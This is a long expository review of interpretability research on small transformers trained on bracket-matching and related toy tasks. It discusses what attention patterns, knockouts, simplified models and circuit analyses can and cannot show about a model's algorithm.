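$$\frac{\mathbf a+6\mathbf b+4\mathbf c-2\mathbf c-2\mathbf b}{16}=\frac{\mathbf a+4\mathbf b+2\mathbf c}{16}$$

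After rescaling, the open bracket's direction **a** has a coefficient of about 0.22 instead of 1. Attention alone therefore doesn't determine the solution, which is what Jain and Wallace would expect. But the two patterns can't be swapped within one model, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's call to consider the other parts of the model too.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the main studies on both sides define explanation in the same narrow way, as identifying the input tokens that matter most for a prediction. It recommends methods designed for that purpose instead of attention. Wen and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by using a definition specific to their task, in which an interpretable pattern is a stack-like one.

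### Tidy patterns in models that copy

Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy Dyck strings, outputting the token already at each position, to show that a tidy attention pattern can be misleading. A four-layer model reached over 96% accuracy, and some of its attention patterns look orderly. The second layer attends to closing brackets of one type and opening brackets of the other, the third to closing brackets, and the fourth never attends to closing brackets of the first type. A one-layer model with over 90% accuracy seems to attend only to closing brackets.

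Copying requires no information from other positions, and attending to closing brackets does not help a model copy an opening one. These maps could still lead someone to suspect that the models were parsing the string.

The residual connection makes this possible because it lets the token's identity bypass attention on its way to the output. Suppose the vector for "(" is (5, 0) and the vector for ")" is (−5, 0). In the layer order that Wen and colleagues prefer, LayerNorm limits the attention output to length one. Whatever the attention weights are, adding this output to the token's vector leaves the first coordinate positive for "(" and negative for ")", so the final map can identify the token from that coordinate's sign.

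Wen and colleagues also prove that, for any query and key matrices in any number of layers, some final output map makes the transformer output zero on every input (Proposition 1). The proof sets the output map's weights and bias to zero. A model's function can therefore be completely independent of its attention patterns.

The proposition is true but too weak to show that attention maps are misleading in practice. With two bracket types, a model that outputs only zeros gives each of the four brackets a probability of 1/4 after every prefix. Such a model has learned nothing, and no successful training run would produce it. The worry about attention maps concerns models that solve their task, which the proposition doesn't cover.

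It is easy to prove that a transformer whose layers all pass every vector on unchanged copies its input perfectly with any query and key matrices. The trained models provide evidence that misleading attention patterns also appear in practice.

However, Wen and colleagues infer from the task that these patterns are uninformative, without blocking the connections to check whether the outputs change. A model that used only the current token could copy every string perfectly, so if the one-layer model's accuracy is only slightly above 90%, attention may be causing some of its errors. The attention pattern would then affect the output without being useful.

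The opposite mistake is also possible. In another four-layer copying model, some heads attend to closing brackets and others to the current position. Wen and colleagues describe attention to the current position as solving the task. But the residual connection also carries the current token, so the attention map cannot show which route the model relies on.

### Testing whether a model depends on a pattern

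Predicting a closing bracket differs from copying because the model often has to get the bracket type from an earlier position. Even then, an attention map alone does not prove that the prediction depends on that position. The evidence for dependence in Sharma and colleagues' models is that knocking out the connection to the last open bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs to chance.

The result of such a test can depend on whether the rest of the model is allowed to change. Wen and colleagues compare two 2019 studies of larger language models that seem to disagree. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled individual heads and left the others unchanged. On most tasks, the head in each layer whose removal did the most damage was not interpretable. Voita and colleagues instead kept training their model while penalizing the number of heads, and most of the remaining heads had recognizable roles,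 such as tracking grammar or attending to rare words.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the studies measure different kinds of importance. When the other heads cannot adapt, a head may seem essential because the rest of the model happens to be tuned to its output. When the other heads can adapt, the surviving heads may be the hardest to replace, but their roles may also change during training. Their importance and meaning may then differ from those of the original heads.

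### Predicting how models treat unfamiliar strings

Attention patterns might also help predict behaviour on new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretations should make such predictions, because two reproducible interpretations of the same mechanism can still imply different behaviour on unfamiliar data.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on 270 transformers that classify strings with one bracket type as valid or invalid. The models have one to three layers and two or four heads per layer, and they also differ in weight decay, starting weights and the order of the training strings.

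The training strings were chosen so that two rules fit them equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no closing bracket comes before its partner. Every valid training string satisfies both rules, and every invalid one breaks both. The 1,000 unfamiliar test strings, such as "))((", have as many opening as closing brackets but are not properly nested, so a model that counts accepts them and a model that checks nesting rejects them.

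All models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their results on unfamiliar strings differed. Sixty-six models accepted every unfamiliar string, as the counting rule predicts, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket. These 18 did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have misclassified half the invalid ones. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training strings, sometimes shifted the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

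### Heads that track violations

To predict which rule a model follows, Li and colleagues looked at how the end-of-string token attends to the brackets in familiar strings. A bracket counts as a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. The string "())(" has one violation:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing brackets | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
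| Violation | no | no | yes | no |
| Violation-detecting head | low weight | low weight | high weight | low weight |
| Sign-matching head | high weight | high weight | low weight | high weight |

A violation-detecting head gives more weight to violations than to other brackets. A sign-matching head does this only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to the other brackets. In every unfamiliar test string, the last bracket brings the count to zero and so is not a violation. A head that still matches signs on these strings therefore gives more weight to the brackets that are not violations.

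Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if its attention weights separate violations from other brackets in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. Of the models that have such heads on familiar strings, 81% have only sign-matching ones. Sign-matching differs from stack-like attention, which finds one particular open bracket.

Hierarchical heads were a good sign that a model checks nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had a hierarchical head. The absence of such a head is therefore much weaker evidence about a model's behaviour than its presence. Li and colleagues connect this with the finding that nearly uniform attention can also solve the task.

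The 96% is hard to interpret on its own, because many models with two or three layers reject most unfamiliar strings anyway. Li and colleagues therefore compared three predictors on models that weren't used in the fitting. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that checks nesting above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Held-out combination of layers and weight decay |
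|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models are chosen at random, the training settings alone best predict whether a model learned the nesting rule. Part of this task is easy because no one-layer model learned the rule or has a hierarchical head. A harder test holds out all models with a particular number of layers and amount of weight decay. It excludes one-layer models, since a group can be scored only if some of its models learned the rule and others did not. In this test, the training settings are almost useless for prediction, but attention patterns still help.

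The general statistics describe where attention falls without reference to nesting. They include its average position, its largest weight, and the share on the last tenth of the string. They predict slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so successful prediction is weaker evidence for a particular interpretation of the heads. Attention clearly contains information about the rule, but people can use that information without understanding the attention pattern.

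Rejecting the unfamiliar strings is also imperfect evidence that a model follows the nesting rule. The correct answer is "invalid" for all of them, so a model that tends to reject anything unusual would also score highly. The test cannot include valid unfamiliar strings, because every nested string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

### Prediction without dependence

Li and colleagues then made attention uniform in every head. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On unfamiliar strings, models with violation-detecting heads became less likely to follow the nesting rule, as one would expect if those heads help, but models with sign-matching heads became more likely to follow it. The results were similar when Li and colleagues changed one head at a time, or replaced each attention pattern with its average over the test strings.

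They conclude that an attention pattern can predict a rule while working against it. This result is important, but it combines two ways of identifying heads. The forecasts use heads that are hierarchical on familiar strings, while the surprising result concerns heads that are sign-matching on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings favour violations on unfamiliar ones.

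When Li and colleagues group the models by their heads on familiar strings, making attention uniform tends to reduce nesting behaviour for both kinds of head. These are the heads that support the forecast, and their average effect is what a simple causal account would predict. Heads identified on unfamiliar strings also correlate with the nesting rule, but their predictive value doesn't match their causal effect. Those heads aren't needed for a forecast, though, because anyone who can run the model on unfamiliar strings can check its answers directly.

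The effects of knocking out a head on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24, so little damage on familiar strings is weak evidence that the head is unimportant on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms may replace the lost attention on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

They found a clearer case of prediction without dependence in 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. The models each have six layers of eight heads and differ essentially only in their random seeds. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model must move "does" to the front. Here, moving the first auxiliary verb gives the same answer as moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. The two rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's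 is "does".

Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that give the main auxiliary more than 20% of the attention on most familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Among those 59, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and these models made up 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so predicting that every model follows it would be right 67% of the time. Only about eight of the 20 models without such a head followed it.

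Replacing the attention in these heads with an average or uniform pattern changed the models' preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. The models therefore did not measurably depend on the original attention pattern, even though it predicted which rule they followed.

It is less clear that the attention pattern reveals which rule a model follows. In every familiar sentence, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to it fits both rules. The link to the main-clause rule appears only when comparing many models whose behaviour on new sentences is known. Without that comparison, someone could not predict a single model's behaviour from its attention map.

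Li and colleagues argue that prediction is worthwhile even without a causal account, much as a genetic correlation can be useful before anyone knows the mechanism. They call the case in which a pattern works against the rule it predicts "a proof of existence", not a general result. Both points seem right, but applying a correlation to one new model requires some reason to think that the model resembles those in which the correlation was found.

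### Simplified models on new strings

Another way to understand an attention pattern is to simplify the vectors that produce it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model still behaves like the original on new data. They trained two-layer, single-head transformers of width 32 on Dyck(20, 10), the language that Sharma and colleagues later used. The second layer of these transformers also mostly attends to the last open bracket.

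Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer by keeping only the few directions along which its queries and keys vary most, by replacing each query and key with the centre of a group of similar vectors, or by putting all the attention on the highest-scoring token. They then compared each simplified model's predictions with those of the original.

With only four of the 32 directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. Its predictions differed considerably on new arrangements, where the original was still almost perfect. Grouping the vectors caused a similar gap. Someone who tested either simplification only on arrangements from training could have mistaken it for a faithful account of the model.

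The simplified models often attended to a bracket at the wrong depth, which tended to differ from the correct depth by an even number. This suggests that the simplifications preserved whether a depth is odd or even but lost finer differences between depths. Parity is a prominent feature of the queries and keys, and a small number of directions captures it. The finer differences vary less and are easier to lose, but the model needs them to find the right bracket.

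The familiar test set was easier than it may seem because it contains only strings of up to 30 tokens, as long arrangements almost never occur twice. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new arrangements, and the results were almost the same as on their test set of long new arrangements. The simplified models therefore differ from the original even on strings like those it was trained on. The gap also appears on new arrangements of at most 32 tokens, so string length cannot fully explain it.

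A simplified model that put all its attention on one token closely matched the original model on new arrangements of brackets, but not on strings deeper than those in training. On the deeper strings, the original closed about 75% of distant brackets correctly, and the simplified model did slightly better. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most weight but still made an error, apparently because it also gave other brackets too much weight. Describing the original as a clean stack lookup would therefore overestimate its accuracy on deeper strings, even though the description identifies the right connection.

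Friedman and colleagues found a related gap in four-layer models trained to continue Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For one head that seems to help copy earlier words, agreement on repeated words fell from 75% on Java to as little as 61% on another language. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, possibly because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

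These experiments simplified one component at a time in small models, and later work has found similar problems with other methods. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a simplified description to the internal vectors of a small two-layer network without attention. As the inputs move further from the original data, the description becomes steadily less faithful to the network, but a version that adapts to the shift stays close to it.

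A simplified model can also do better than the original on tasks other than bracket matching. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trains a neural network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income distribution, then trains a linear model to imitate it. The linear model has a larger prediction error than the network on the middle group and the poorest tenth, but a smaller one on the richest tenth (about 0.84 compared with 0.93). As with the deeper bracket strings, someone who judged the original by the simplified model would overestimate how well the original does, in this case on the richest tenth.

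## Circuit analysis when several explanations fit

An attention pattern is easier to interpret together with the components that use it. A circuit is a set of components and connections that produce some behaviour, and circuit analysis is the attempt to find that set and explain what each part does. In a bracket model, a circuit might consist of a first layer that computes depth, a second-layer head that attends to the last unclosed bracket, and a feed-forward network that turns that bracket's type into a prediction.

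In their title, Wen and colleagues call transformers "uninterpretable with myopic methods". They call a method myopic only if it examines individual components in isolation. They also write that researchers can still reach a circuit-level understanding of a particular model. This is compatible with the title because the proofs show how much researchers cannot determine from one component, but do not limit what they can learn by examining several together.

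### What the argument rules out

The argument does count against the common practices of inferring a model's algorithm from the attention of a single head or layer and of interpreting a single weight matrix in isolation. A perfect model can give the last open bracket as little as 6% of the attention weight, and Theorem 3 shows that networks computing different functions can share an identical weight matrix.

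The work of Wen and colleagues also counts against assuming that a trained model works like a hand-built one. They expect comparisons between the two to be unreliable unless training deliberately steered the transformer towards the algorithm, as in the RASP experiments of Weiss and colleagues. This part of their argument rests mainly on the training runs, not on the proofs.

A knockout changes a single connection, but the result depends on how the entire network responds, so the method is not myopic in this sense. The main experiment of Sharma and colleagues therefore falls outside the criticism, though the criticism would apply to a circuit diagram drawn by interpreting a dozen attention maps one at a time.

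Wen and colleagues suggest that future work look for circuits that meet three conditions from Kevin Wang and colleagues' study of a circuit in GPT-2. The circuit should perform the task as well as the full model (faithfulness), include every component the model uses for the task (completeness), and include nothing else (minimality). These conditions are harder to meet when a network has redundant components.

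### Why a head's importance depends on the test

Redundant components can also explain why studies seem to disagree about which attention heads matter. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time and found that most of the important ones were uninterpretable, while Voita and colleagues let the model adapt during pruning and found that most of the remaining heads had recognizable functions.

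Both results could come from the same network. In a hypothetical model with three heads, heads A and B each retrieve the type of the last open bracket. Head C adds the same fixed vector at every position, and the feed-forward network has learned to depend on that vector.

| Head | Effect of removing only this head | Result of pruning with further training |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, because B supplies the type | A or B survives |
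| B | None, because A supplies the type | A or B survives |
| C | Large, because the feed-forward network receives unfamiliar inputs | The network drops C and adjusts a bias instead |

Removing one head at a time makes head C look most important, although it is not involved in matching brackets. Pruning keeps a head that retrieves the bracket type because the model cannot do the task without one.

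Wen and colleagues consider the test with adaptation more practical because ordinary training doesn't prepare a transformer for losing a head, and several heads may carry out one operation jointly. But further training can change what the heads do, so testing a claim about one particular trained model requires removing heads in combination while leaving the other weights unchanged. Removing A and B together would reveal their role.

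Testing every combination of heads is easy in a two-layer model with one head per layer, because there are only three. Li and colleagues' language models have 48 heads each, which gives about 280 trillion combinations.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Wen and colleagues found different attention patterns in networks trained from different seeds, but each of those networks could still have exactly one correct explanation. Redundant heads raise the separate question of whether a single network can have several correct explanations, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

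One study trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively for explanations. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and no attention, and it computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers searched in two ways. In the first, they started from the network, deleted neurons and connections, kept every circuit that still computed XOR perfectly, and tried to label each remaining neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons whose values match its intermediate steps.

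Even a network with two hidden neurons can have more than one labelling. Suppose that s is the number of inputs equal to 1, that the neurons compute

$$h_1=s,\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,2s-1)$$

and that the network outputs 3h₁ − 2h₂, where anything above 1/2 counts as 1.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

XOR means "OR but not AND". We can read h₁ as OR by treating every value above 0 as true, and h₂ as AND by treating only 3 as true. We can also read h₁ as AND by treating only 2 as true, and h₂ as OR. Both readings fit every row of the table.

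An interchange intervention can distinguish these explanations. Like activation patching, it replaces an internal value with the one from another input. Suppose we run the network on 0 and 0 but set h₁ to 2, its value for 1 and 1. If h₁ is OR, then OR is true and AND is false, so the output should be 1. If h₁ is AND, the output should be 0. The actual output is 6, which counts as 1, so only the reading of h₁ as OR fits.

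Méloux and colleagues applied this stricter test when they started from an algorithm, and many explanations still passed:

| Search in the XOR network | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent gate labellings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Labelled circuits in total | 45,543 |
| Ways to place two candidate algorithms that pass every interchange test | 159 |

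Both candidate algorithms had placements that passed, so the test identified neither a single algorithm nor a single location for it.

Larger networks had more explanations. As hidden-layer width grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700 (among networks with at least one). No network had exactly one labelled circuit. These counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

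The problem persisted in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contain 3,209 circuits that work perfectly on the training images, and combining any of them with the unchanged earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network.

The totals probably overstate how much the explanations differ, because a circuit that works with or without an idle connection is counted twice. But Méloux and colleagues report that most of the explanations are incompatible and that choosing the simplest circuit still leaves more than one.

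A more important limitation is that XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so an explanation has few cases to fit. A bracket model has to handle an enormous number of prefixes, each of which could rule out some explanations. Méloux and colleagues found evidence for this effect when they trained networks on more than one logic gate at once, as the number of explanations fell between one gate and four. But bracket transformers are also much larger than these networks, which could allow more explanations, so it is hard to say whether they would have more or fewer overall.

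### Choosing tests that separate explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by some of the same researchers, uses a simpler network to show which tests help tell competing explanations apart. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Someone could explain the output by A alone, by B alone, or by both. Leaving a node out of an explanation means fixing its value at 0.

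| Intervention | Actual output | Only A | Only B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, the circuits with only A, only B, and both A and B all fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct one, which has both, and leaves a tie between the other two. The interventions rule out the two smaller circuits and leave the correct one.

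Further tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, it is hard to know which tests to run, because a backup pathway may become active only on certain inputs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. To catch similar errors, the paper recommends applying each interpretability method to networks with random weights. In one experiment, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing in every layer of the language model BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable in any layer from probes on 100 randomized versions of the model.

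The same check would be useful for depth probes in bracket models. An untrained transformer usually attends almost uniformly, which averages opening and closing brackets, so its vectors may already contain much information about depth. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic test, because if the trained model beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

### Two algorithms that researchers can tell apart

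Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a more encouraging example in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. The networks in their main comparison arrange the numbers in a circle. Some use a "Clock" algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. Others use a "Pizza" algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and checks which slice of the circle it falls into.

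Pizza and Clock networks can both be perfectly accurate, but they differ in how confident they are on different inputs. A Pizza network is less confident when two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Zhong and colleagues scored networks from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that confidence depends less on the distance between the numbers. Their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85.

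The Pizza network also runs several copies of the algorithm in parallel, each on its own circle. One circle alone gives 32.8% accuracy, while three give 91.4%. An explanation of only one circle would describe a real part of the network but leave out most of what makes it accurate.

Zhong and colleagues also mapped when each algorithm appears. Stronger attention favours the Clock, and wider networks need stronger attention before they switch to it. A similar map of bracket models, by width and number of bracket types, could help explain why Wen and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues found such different attention patterns.

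### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply that an explanation only needs to be useful for predicting or controlling the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, for example, describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists don't have to choose between them.

This reply is good if the two explanations agree about every intervention that matters, but weaker if they agree only about the tests run so far. In the network with two copies of X, the explanation that mentions only A correctly predicts every normal output, but wrongly predicts that disabling A would break the network. It would mislead someone who wanted to remove a behaviour by disabling A.

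Another reply is that competing explanations may agree at a coarser level. We can say that the network passes on a copy of X without deciding whether A or B carries it. Similarly, two bracket models could both use attention to carry the type directly from the last open bracket to the position that needs it, even if they do this in different layers.

A description can be too coarse to identify the mechanism. For example, "the model works out the type of the last open bracket" is true of any model that closes brackets reliably, including one with uniform attention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that current methods for matching a network to a higher-level algorithm can succeed even on random networks. A coarse explanation therefore still has to rule out specific alternatives.

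### Testing whether a model looks up the last open bracket

Take the claim "this model closes brackets by looking up the last open one". The main alternative is the cancellation account, in which attention collects the types of all open brackets, matched pairs cancel, and the feed-forward network picks out the top of the stack. The two accounts make the following predictions:

| Test | Lookup | Cancellation |
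|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the last open bracket | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Move the attention output for the stack "( [" to a position at depth 1 | "]" | ")" |
| Hide most closing brackets in a long run of matched pairs | Prediction survives | Prediction fails |

The knockout alone can't distinguish a lookup from cancellation. In a model that relies on cancellation, the last open bracket is also the only source of its type, so blocking it is just as harmful. The evidence for a lookup is stronger in Sharma and colleagues' models because the last open bracket also receives an attention weight of about 0.98. The other tokens share the remaining 0.02, so together they could matter as much only if some of their value vectors were about 50 times as long. One can check this by multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector.

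A knockout should be tested in the first layer, the second layer and both at once, because the bracket type could take a different route in each. Even with the direct connection blocked in both layers, the type can take an indirect route, where another token reads it in the first layer and passes it on in the second. Blocking this route as well could disturb the depth count. A less disruptive method is to leave all attention weights unchanged and replace only the value vector that a connection carries. For "[(())", the replacement would come from the same position in "((())". If replacing it on the direct connection in the second layer changes the prediction from "]" to ")", and replacing it on all other routes has no effect, the direct connection carries the type.

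With at least three bracket types, one can test how the feed-forward network uses the information it receives. The test takes the second layer's attention output at the end of "([()", where "(" and "[" are open, and inserts it at the end of "{()", where only "{" is open. In a lookup model, the attention output contains the type of the last open bracket, so the model should predict "]" as the closing bracket. In the cancellation model that Wen and colleagues construct, the output contains both types, and at depth 1 the feed-forward network should choose the round one and predict ")". If the model still predicts "}", the attention output did not determine the type.

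**Longer strings.** The string "[" followed by 200 copies of "()" has 401 tokens, which is within the range that Sharma and colleagues used for training. At the last token, a researcher can hide the other 199 closing brackets from the second layer only, which keeps the first layer's depth count intact. A lookup model gives those brackets almost no weight and should still predict "]". In a cancellation model with uniform attention, 199 opening brackets would have no closing brackets to cancel them. After rescaling, the direction for "[" would have a coefficient of only about 0.005, and the model should fail to identify the bracket type. Testing strings longer than those in training requires a model without learned position vectors, because a model that uses them has none for the extra positions.

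Each seed produces its own network, so the full set of tests should be run on every one and any exceptions reported. One of Sharma and colleagues' bracket models worked differently from the rest. If ten seeds all pass, up to about 26% of training runs could still work in another way, at 95% confidence. If 40 seeds all pass, that limit falls to about 7%.

Bracket matching suits such tests because each answer depends on one earlier token. Sharma and colleagues point out that this may encourage models to concentrate their attention, and that tasks which combine several pieces of information could lead to more distributed solutions. Blocking a single connection may reveal much less in those tasks.
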